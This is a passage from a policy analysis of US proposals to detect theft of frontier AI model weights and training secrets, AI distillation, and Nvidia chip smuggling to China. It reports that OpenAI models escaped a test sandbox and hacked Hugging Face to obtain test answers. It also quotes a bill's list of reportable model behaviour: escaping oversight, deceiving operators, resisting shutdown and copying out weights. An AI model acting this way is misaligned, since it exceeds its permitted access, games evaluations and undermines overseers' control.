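A thief who copies a model's weights and has enough chips can use the model the same day, and can remove its safeguards with further training. Of the five kinds of report, officials would learn of the theft directly only from an incident report, and only if the lab had noticed the theft.

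A thief can also steal a lab's training methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues note in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years of unpublished methods would let a thief train an equivalent model with an eighth of the computing power that published methods require. A country short of chips could gain more from those methods than from a copy of one model.

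Training secrets are harder to guard than weights because they are in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can be passed on in conversation. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Reports about chips or training runs would not reveal such a theft. An incident report could if the law listed trade-secret theft as a reportable event, but neither House bill on incident reporting does so explicitly.

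Distillation requires no break-in. A developer opens accounts with an American lab, sends its model many questions, and trains another model on the answers. The evidence is in the lab's own records of its users. A customer report covers companies that rent computing power, so it would miss a distiller that buys only answers and trains its model in its own country.

### What a cluster report shows after a theft

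Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes. The weights file is then one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

Under the schedule BIS proposed in 2024, a company whose weights were stolen on April 16 would next have had to notify the government on July 15, 90 days later.

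Reports of a cluster's location and computing power would not reveal the theft of model weights, even if the company filed them every hour, because copying a file changes neither. The thief could then run the model on chips in China, where no American reporting duty applies.

The lab's own network limits how fast a thief can copy the weights. If the lab caps outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them at 100 megabits per second, copying the file takes about 22 hours. At 10 megabits per second it takes just over nine days, and security staff are much more likely to notice. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the security of unreleased models, reports that Anthropic has described limits on outgoing traffic. An official assessing how easily someone could steal a model would learn more from asking the lab one question about such limits than from a full count of its chips.

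### How well the labs protect their weights

The better argument for a developer report is that it could show officials which labs have weak security before anyone steals their model weights. The usual measure of that security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), which defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
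|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organizations, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The best of those organizations, in most operations to which they give top priority |

Labs do not publish their security level, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

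If these estimates are about right, the labs can hold off a criminal gang but not a serious effort by the Chinese state, which supports the claim that they cannot keep a determined state out. Officials would also not need a new law to learn that the industry's security is weak as a whole. A report could add detail about each company, such as whether it limits outgoing traffic, lets only approved programs run on sensitive machines, and protects its internal models as strongly as its public ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that some internal models need stronger protection than public ones, because companies keep versions without safeguards for testing.

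Asking a lab only about its weights could make it look safer than it is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate five-level scale for training secrets, and give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2. The top levels for secrets include isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on travel and communication, which would change how researchers work. Some measures may be impossible without the government's help.

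Officials could use the answers in several ways. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Those agencies could use the answers to identify the weakest lab and start there. Lohn suggests a tougher approach, in which Congress would demand assurances that AI companies can protect their technology before the government gives them the energy, permits and financial backing they want.

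The FRONTIER Act would provide some of this information. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework that includes how it secures its weights. It could redact sensitive details from the public version but would have to send the Under Secretary the full text. The yearly audit would check whether the company follows its own framework, so a company that promised little could pass easily. Two other provisions partly make up for this. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and independent organizations would judge whether the very largest developers' frameworks are adequate.

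### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Unlike a report on security measures, an incident report describes an actual theft. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, on June 25. The bill contains no compute threshold. It would cover models and developers that the Secretary of Commerce decides could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and the Secretary would have 180 days to make that decision.

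A covered developer would have seven days to report once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that one of the following has happened:

- a model has tried to escape human oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems;
- someone has gained unauthorized access to the weights, stolen them, or made a credible attempt to steal them, or a model has tried to copy weights out on its own;
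- a model has shown abilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks;
- a model has shown, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research, with possibly serious effects on security;
- a model has shown abilities that could materially help someone acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- one of these events was likely and would have been a serious danger, but luck or an outsider prevented it;
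- anything else that the Secretary adds by regulation.

The wording on attempted theft is unclear because it refers to weights that "the developer reasonably assesses had a credible prospect of obtaining" without saying who had that prospect. Presumably it means the thief. On that reading, a company would not have to report every suspicious email, but it would judge for itself how close a thief had come.

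Reports would have to identify any known or suspected attacker, the route of the attack and the weakness that let the attacker in. Commerce could pass the reports to intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Counterintelligence officers could not undo the theft, but they could look for an insider, close the route, and warn the military that another government may have the model.

Commerce would also have to notify ten members of Congress: the top Democrat and Republican in each chamber and the chairs of six committees, including both intelligence committees. It would have to do so within 48 hours if a report showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days otherwise. The list leaves out the chairs of House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, the committees that handle export controls, so neither would have a right to be told even if a Chinese agency had stolen a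 frontier model.

#### The bar on regulating

To encourage candor, the bill would prohibit federal, state and local governments from using the reports to regulate the company that filed them or to bring an enforcement action against it. Courts also could not admit the reports as evidence against the company. Prosecutors and plaintiffs could still act on evidence they obtained independently, and Commerce could punish a company for failing to report.

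The bar has a large exception for using a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. Suppose a company reports that a thief copied its weights through a server that it had failed to update. If Commerce then orders the company to fix its servers, Commerce is regulating the company on the basis of its own report, but also preventing another theft. The company could cite the bar and Commerce the exception, and the text does not settle which applies. This matters because the bill needs votes from legislators who dislike regulation, who will want the bar to apply, and from those who worry most about China, who will want the exception to apply.

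### The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours

The FRONTIER Act would require faster reports of a narrower set of events.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that Commerce designates | Any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Incidents involving weights | Unauthorized access, theft, credible attempts | Unauthorized access, modification, removal |
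| Time limit | Seven days at most | 72 hours |
| Starting point | The developer knows or reasonably believes that it happened | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |

The time limits may differ less than they appear to, because Moran's bill would let Commerce set a deadline shorter than seven days and would require it to demand faster reports when there is an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. A company that hid a theft for 30 days could owe up to $60 million under Moran's bill and $30 million under the FRONTIER Act.

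Both bills go well beyond existing state laws. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the fourth concerns models that deceive their developers. A developer would therefore have no duty to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model's weights if nobody was hurt. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), three of the FRONTIER Act's four reporting triggers require no harm, and unauthorized access to weights is one of those three.

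The more important difference between the two House bills is how they treat failed attempts. Suppose one group attacks five labs by the same route. Four stop it, and the fifth notices nothing. Under Moran's bill, the four would have to report the attempts if they were credible, and Commerce could use what it learned to tell the fifth where to look. Under the FRONTIER Act, the four would have to report only if the attackers had reached the weights. For counterintelligence, Moran's bill is better on this point even with its longer time limit, because reports from other labs could expose a theft that the victim had missed.

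### Thefts that the lab does not notice

Under either bill, the reporting period begins only when the company has reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so a company does not have to report a theft it never notices.

Labs can report only the thefts they detect, which weakens the argument for reporting where hawks most need it, against state agencies. Labs' current defenses are estimated to be designed for criminals and insiders. A state agency skilled enough to get past them is also more likely to leave no trace. Officials would probably hear mostly about less skilled thieves, and a year without reports could mean either that no theft occurred or that labs failed to detect one.

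A reporting duty can discourage a company from looking for what it would have to report. Arnold and Llerena describe this problem for risk assessments. If a company must report what an assessment finds, but no law sets a minimum standard for assessments, it has a reason to do them badly or skip them. The same applies to break-ins, since a company that keeps few records of who opened its weights files will seldom have grounds for a "reasonable belief". A law could counter this by requiring companies to keep such records and let an outside team test their defenses. These requirements would probably do more to expose theft than a shorter deadline.

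American intelligence might find a stolen model on a Chinese network before the lab knows about the theft. The government would then have to warn the company, and a company's duty to report does not create a channel for that. Lohn recommends strengthening the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for network defense, so that they can exchange such information with companies. If Congress cannot pass a law, Lohn adds, CISA might be able to order AI companies to report breaches, much as another agency has issued cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railways.

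### Four incidents from 2026

Nobody is known to have taken model weights from OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026. But both companies had security incidents that show what the two House bills would have covered.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that a group of unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos through a contractor's access in April, on the day its limited release began. They could use one of the world's most capable hacking tools, but there is no sign that they got its weights. The incident would therefore fall outside the clauses on weights in both bills. A lawyer might argue that the near-miss clause in Moran's bill covers it, if nothing but the users' good intentions prevented an attack. Leaving out such incidents is a serious omission for a national-security law, since someone can use the model to break into a network without having a copy of it.

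In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model in a sandbox, an environment without internet access. The models broke out through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena conclude that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report this, partly because it is hard to show that the incident increased the risk of catastrophe.

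The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report because it covers "loss of control" of a model even if nobody is hurt, although it does not define the phrase. Moran's bill lists unauthorized access to systems by a model. It exempts behavior that comes solely from a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI's test was supposed to stay in the sandbox and was not designed to provoke an attack on another company. Either way, the deadline would have run from the day OpenAI had reason to suspect its own models, a date the public does not know.

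Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9 on an accusation of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights. If the accusation is true, the device was meant to capture conversations, which is how Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect training secrets to leak. Neither bill would clearly have required a report of the incident, though law enforcement already knew about it, having made the arrest.

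The same month, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, announced that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations, and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk. The FRONTIER Act would not have required a report. Moran's bill would have required one only if the agents had been trying to steal the weights and Anthropic itself had judged that they had a credible chance of succeeding.

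All four incidents became public without a federal reporting duty. At most one would clearly have been reportable under the bills' main provisions, and it was an escape by a model rather than a theft. To learn about the early stages of an espionage campaign, Congress would have to add unauthorized use of restricted models and theft of training secrets to the list of reportable incidents, though under Moran's bill the Secretary could do this by regulation.

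### Distillation

The American government's most detailed accusations are about distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of sending its Claude models 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Defense One (2026). That averages about 670 requests per account, which a busy programmer might send in a few weeks, so no single account has to look suspicious. The same month, OpenAI wrote to the House committee on China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still attempting distillation.

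The White House followed on April 23 with a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. The memorandum attributed "industrial-scale" campaigns to entities based mainly in China but named no company. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), it committed the administration to sharing information with American developers, helping them coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

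In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. They also used "transfer stations", a gray market of intermediaries that hide the source of requests, and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked one.

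China rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called them unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chen and Li (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

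The ministry is right that distillation is a common technique, and the American agencies also call it legitimate and useful in research. The agencies object to false accounts, evasion of regional blocks and breach of the labs' terms of use, which the ministry's point does not address. Their claim that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy is harder to assess. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These show that the companies value the American models' answers, but not how much of their own models' ability comes from those answers.

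Some of the advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Later versions of V3 could explain part of the discrepancy, but not the mid-2025 end date. Dated, standardized reports from the American labs would make these claims easier to check.

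Distillation also does less damage than theft of weights in at least one respect. A thief with the weights would catch up with the stolen model immediately, but a developer who distills a model tends to stay behind, because the new model learns from answers the original has already given. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this point about distillation on the day of the advisory: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us."

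#### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The House bill on distillation relies on voluntary reports. As introduced in April, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, H.R. 8283, would direct the Commerce Department to set up a confidential channel for owners of closed models to quickly share information about "model extraction attacks". The government would have 180 days to assess which foreign entities had carried out such attacks or supplied the false accounts used in them. It would then publish a list of attackers and consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts the American technology that foreign companies can buy. It could also freeze their American assets. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, estimated that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved would cost $35 million through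 2031.

Despite its title, the bill may not cover theft of weights. Its statement of purpose mentions weights among the things that extraction attacks acquire, but its legally binding definition describes unauthorized extraction through "querying" that evades access controls, uses false credentials or breaks the owner's terms. A hacker who copies the weights from a server has not queried the model.

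Voluntary reporting may be enough for distillation. The victim wants the federal government to act against a competitor, and American labs came forward in February although no law required it. A lab whose weights have been stolen has more reason to keep quiet, because customers and investors might conclude that it was careless. If Congress makes only one kind of report compulsory, the case is stronger for theft of weights.

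For distillation, the harder task is combining evidence, because the Chinese companies spread their requests over several American developers, cloud platforms and intermediaries, and each sees only part of the activity. The three agencies recommend that the companies receiving these requests compare their data, but uncertainty about antitrust law limits what competitors will tell each other, according to Just Security. Reports to Commerce would avoid some of this problem, because each company would be informing the government rather than a rival. Commerce could then look for accounts that were opened together, used at full capacity from the first day, and aimed at the same abilities in different models.

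Lohn doubts that the bill is strong enough to achieve what its title describes, though it might help make these methods explicitly illegal. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from an AI policy think tank, argues that Washington should also address the connection between distillation and access to advanced chips. A Chinese developer that has collected billions of tokens of answers from American models still needs computing power to train on them.

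## Detecting chip smuggling

Chinese developers get the newest American chips either by renting them in data centers abroad, which has mostly been legal, or by buying them from smugglers. Advocates argue that compute reporting would expose the smuggling. Nearly every smuggled chip is first sold by a company subject to American law. If sellers reported what they sold and owners reported what they held, a smuggled chip would appear in the sellers' reports but not the owners'.

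Chips are reaching China in large numbers. But comparing the two lists is harder than it sounds, and most of the smuggling alleged so far went through buyers outside the United States, who would not have to file domestic reports.

### How a chip gets to China

Nvidia designs its chips in California, and contractors manufacture most of them in Taiwan. Companies such as Supermicro and Dell build them into servers, usually with eight chips each. Smugglers normally enter the supply chain after this step, as customers. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 that all involved shell companies and false paperwork.

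The smuggler's company can buy the servers inside the United States or abroad, and this determines what a domestic report could record.

| Step | Domestic purchase | Foreign purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Mostly Taiwan | Mostly Taiwan |
| Server assembly | United States or abroad | United States or abroad |
| Sale to the smuggler's company | United States, no export license needed | Often Southeast Asia |
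| Export | Illegal, with false paperwork | Can be legal |
| Shipment into China | Direct or through a third country | From the buyer's country |
| Resale to the user | China | China |

The last step, selling the chips in China, happens fairly openly because Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that America restricts. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a New York Times reporter who found nearly 100 stores offering restricted chips in 2024. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

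### The prosecutions

In November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 people charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Three of the cases on Epoch AI's list began with purchases by small American companies:

- Hao Global, in Texas, sent the equivalent of 1,776 H100s that reached China, according to a plea deal.
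- Prosecutors accuse the people behind ALX Solutions, in California, of smuggling about 1,600 H100s.
- Janford Realtor, a Florida company with a name suggesting real estate, was the front in a case over 400 A100s, an older chip. Together they have the computing power of about 126 H100s.

The Supermicro case is far larger. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company in March 2026. The indictment alleges that Supermicro employees sent servers worth $2.5 billion, with roughly 80,000 chips, to a front company that passed most of them on to China. The only amount it specifically alleges reached China is $510 million worth, in April and May 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) identifies the front company as OBON, a firm in Bangkok.

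### How many chips

The best-known early estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It estimated how many vendors were selling the chips and multiplied that by a plausible volume for each. At the median, smuggling would have supplied 10% of the AI training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

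Epoch AI's newer estimate covers everything smuggled through the end of 2025 and approaches the number from both ends of the route:

1. On the export side, its researchers added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100 equivalents. They reduced the total for allegations that may be false and for chips that may never have reached China. They then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The result was 530,000.
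2. On the Chinese side, they used a version of the CNAS method and got 700,000.

The combined median is 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

The two methods roughly agree, but this is weak evidence because the top of each range is about nine or ten times the bottom, so they could hardly have disagreed. The most important assumption is the detection rate, which Epoch AI took partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught as often. Still, even the low end of the range is far more than the three small American cases combined.

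In December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gave a higher figure, reporting that the research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips to China. Tom's Hardware, in a headline in *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, converted this to as many as 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt each. A Blackwell chip needs closer to two kilowatts when its share of the server and cooling is included, so 750,000 chips may be a better estimate.

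Customs data support the claim that the trade is large. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the average in the Supermicro case. Some of the difference is probably ordinary servers, which share a customs category with AI servers. Nanos and colleagues think many of the servers are AI servers because the average price of servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia is $350,000 to $450,000.

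### Comparing sales with holdings

Governments can compare the customs data they already keep without placing new obligations on companies, but this comparison can't identify the smuggler. Compute reporting is supposed to do that by letting governments make the same kind of comparison with company records.

Suppose sellers report that American buyers have bought 2 million chips, and owners report holding 1.8 million. Nobody can conclude that smugglers took the other 200,000, because honest companies also have chips that would not appear in a report on working clusters. With invented but reasonable numbers:

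| Innocent reason for a missing chip | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| In transit or in storage | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Kept as a spare part | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Failed or retired | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Resold to an owner too small to report | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 240,000 |

The gap of 200,000 is within this range, so it could contain 100,000 smuggled chips or none. Only a gap above 240,000, or 12% of sales, would show that something was wrong. If the low estimates were correct, smugglers could take 140,000 chips before the gap passed that point, which is CNAS's median estimate for a year of smuggling into China.

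National totals are therefore nearly useless for catching smugglers, but comparing purchases with working chips works much better for a single buyer. At the same 12%, a company that bought 2,000 chips could explain 240 missing ones, but if it had no working servers, it would have to explain all 2,000. If it said it had resold them, officials could ask for the next buyer's name and check there. This requires resellers to report too, and it works best if the reports include serial numbers.

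Smugglers can also lie about what they hold. In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen cites an investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. Prosecutors can charge a false report as a separate offense, but someone has to visit the building, preferably without warning, to find out that the report is false.

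A sales record can be useful even without a report on holdings. According to Grunewald, the servers that OBON reportedly received would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total. An official who saw $2.5 billion of sales to one little-known firm in Bangkok could have asked where the firm planned to house the servers.

### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, comes closest to testing this comparison. Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, placed them in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The case became a scandal at Nvidia in November 2026, but the government's investigation began earlier.

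The Justice and Commerce Departments have confirmed the main dates. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In its statement of November 17, 2026, the department announced no charges against Megaspeed and gave no number of missing chips.

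According to news reports that Grunewald collected, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the government's request. The missing 50,000 were 37% of the total, three times the allowance in the example above.

The gap did not settle whether Megaspeed had smuggled chips. Nvidia later said that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many it found there. Chips in storage would be an innocent explanation for the gap. But Nvidia also told officials that it had visited eight data center operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips. Singapore's police found no offense but are still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed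 probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

Megaspeed is known to have bought a very large number of chips, and officials on two continents suspected it of smuggling, but the smuggling is still only an allegation. Regular sales records would have helped investigators at the start by giving them the figures they had to request from Nvidia months into the case. An American cluster report would not have helped, because Megaspeed is a foreign company with data centers outside the United States.

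### The chips behind Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of China's strongest models, in July 2026. Kratsios, the President's science adviser, soon accused the company of using restricted chips, but published no technical evidence. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes Kratsios as writing that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training.

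In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* described a test that needs only a model's published weights. Training usually starts from random numbers whose pattern depends on the chip that generated them, and traces of that pattern remain in the finished weights. The test searches for hardware that would reproduce those traces. It matched K3 to Nvidia's GB200 or GB300, both Blackwell chips, and was correct for each of 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

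This is strong evidence that Moonshot started K3 on Blackwell chips, and it makes it likely that the company also trained the model on them. It does not show where the chips were. Moonshot could have used smuggled servers in China or rented servers in Thailand. American rules generally allowed such rentals at the time if the servers' owner was not Chinese.

Another set of documents does place restricted chips in China. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, summarizes Bloomberg's report on a $64.8 million deal for 32 servers in the western city of Qingyang. The servers belong to a drone distributor, which bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained an export license.

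The documents provide little evidence about K3, even if they are accurate. Moonshot supposedly signed the deal in August, after it had released the model. The servers contain B300 chips, which leave a different fingerprint from the one in K3's weights. 32 servers with eight chips each would have only 256 chips, while Unemployment Labs estimates that K3 took 2,000 to 3,000.

### Far below the cluster trigger

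The cluster trigger that BIS proposed in 2024 equals about 100,000 H100s or 40,000 Blackwell chips. Hao Global's chips were less than 2% of that amount, and the whole cluster that trained K3 would have been between 5% and 8%.

K3 would probably have fallen below the training trigger as well. Take the top of Unemployment Labs' best estimate, 3,000 chips for three months, with the 35% utilization it assumes:

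3,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations.

This is a fifth of 10^26, or two fifths if Moonshot used the faster 8-bit format. So a reporting law written for frontier training in America would miss the typical smuggled lot and even a cluster large enough to train one of China's best models.

Lowering the reporting threshold would be of limited help. Even a fiftieth of the proposed level, or 2,000 H100s, would be too high to cover the Hao Global and ALX cases. A threshold of 1,000 would cover anyone with roughly $25 million worth of chips, probably including universities, banks and startups. Smugglers can also keep servers boxed until they are shipped abroad, and unconnected machines are not a reportable cluster, however many there are.

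The chip-transfer record does not have this problem because the seller files it, and most sellers are not smugglers. But it would need to count what each buyer acquires over time, not only large single sales. A shell company that wants 1,600 chips can order 100 from each of 16 sellers. None of the sellers would notice anything odd, but Commerce could add up the orders if all 16 reported them. The record would still depend on the seller's honesty, and if the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, some of the people with access to the sales records were part of the scheme.

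### How much happens after a legal export

In Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, Hao Global, ALX and Janford account for about 3,500 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents, or just over 1%. Three cases with buyers in Southeast Asia account for about 262,000, or 93%. They are Supermicro, Megaspeed and Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company whose chief executive has pleaded not guilty to charges there. If the known cases are typical, records of sales inside the United States would cover a tiny share of smuggled chips.

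The three foreign cases may not be typical. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-export from the United States is the largest source of China's restricted chips, though they reserve the detailed data for paying subscribers. A few enormous foreign deals are also easier to notice than many small domestic ones. It would take about 150 undetected cases of Hao Global's size to match the three foreign cases. That is a lot, but not absurd if vendors in China are filling orders of 200 or 300 chips.

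CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that two American buyers of these chips were Chinese-owned. Some such buyers have leased or resold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Buying the chips in California does not require an export license, so Commerce has no application to review. A sales record naming the buyer's ultimate owner would fill that gap.

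New export rules may push more smugglers toward American sellers. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, a requirement BIS justified by the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If the licenses make chips harder to buy in those countries, smugglers have more reason to set up companies in the United States and buy them there. The rule exempts shipments to qualifying companies with American headquarters, but exporters have to report these shipments, so a narrow version of the chip-transfer record already exists.

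### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would address diversion abroad by checking where exported chips are. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable, reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted to a forbidden destination.

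Commerce would choose the mechanism. The options include inspections, company statements and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Some of these would provide much stronger evidence than others. For example, a statement from Megaspeed that its chips were in Malaysia would have added little to its denial.

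Inspections are better, but the bill calls them "periodic". Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company could move evidence before inspectors arrive unless visits are random or at very short notice. Smugglers already seem to prepare for visits, judging by the copied serial numbers in Allen's testimony.

The location signal is based on how quickly a chip replies to a message from a trusted server, using a code that only that chip can produce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai needs at least 38 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, while a chip across the border in Malaysia can reply in a few. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, and so can't make a distant chip appear close. The method fails if someone extracts the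 secret code from the chip, and it can't locate a chip that is switched off. Officials would have to decide how many unresponsive chips are suspicious. Spares and failures would complicate that judgment, as they do when comparing sales with holdings.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed the account.

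As introduced in May 2025, the bill would also have required exporters to tell Commerce promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been the target of tampering. Like reports of stolen model weights, these reports would cover only what the company noticed. But Nvidia would have had a discrepancy to report when its count at Megaspeed was 50,000 chips short.

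Location checks are a better tool than domestic compute reporting for detecting chips diverted after a legal export. They follow the chip to the country where most of the alleged smuggling took place, and they work as well for a batch of 400 chips as for 50,000. They are weaker when the smuggler buys in America, since the bill's requirement applies to exported chips and Hao Global would not have asked for a tracking mechanism. Nvidia might close this gap if it finds it simpler to put location signals in every chip it makes. Otherwise, Congress would have to require sellers to report who buys large numbers of chips inside the United States.

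## Reporting foreign customers of American cloud companies

Sales records and location checks help officials track a chip, but a Chinese company that rents computing power never receives one. It opens an account with a cloud company, sends its code and data over the internet, and downloads the finished model. This remote access leaves a gap in the controls. As TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains, a Chinese company that cannot legally buy a cutting-edge Nvidia chip can still rent time on one.

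Advocates of customer reporting want American cloud companies to find out who their foreign customers are and tell the government. President Trump ordered the first step, identity checks, in January 2021. No such duty has taken effect, and BIS's November 2026 rule restricting remote access seems to stop at the American border.

### Why renting has been legal

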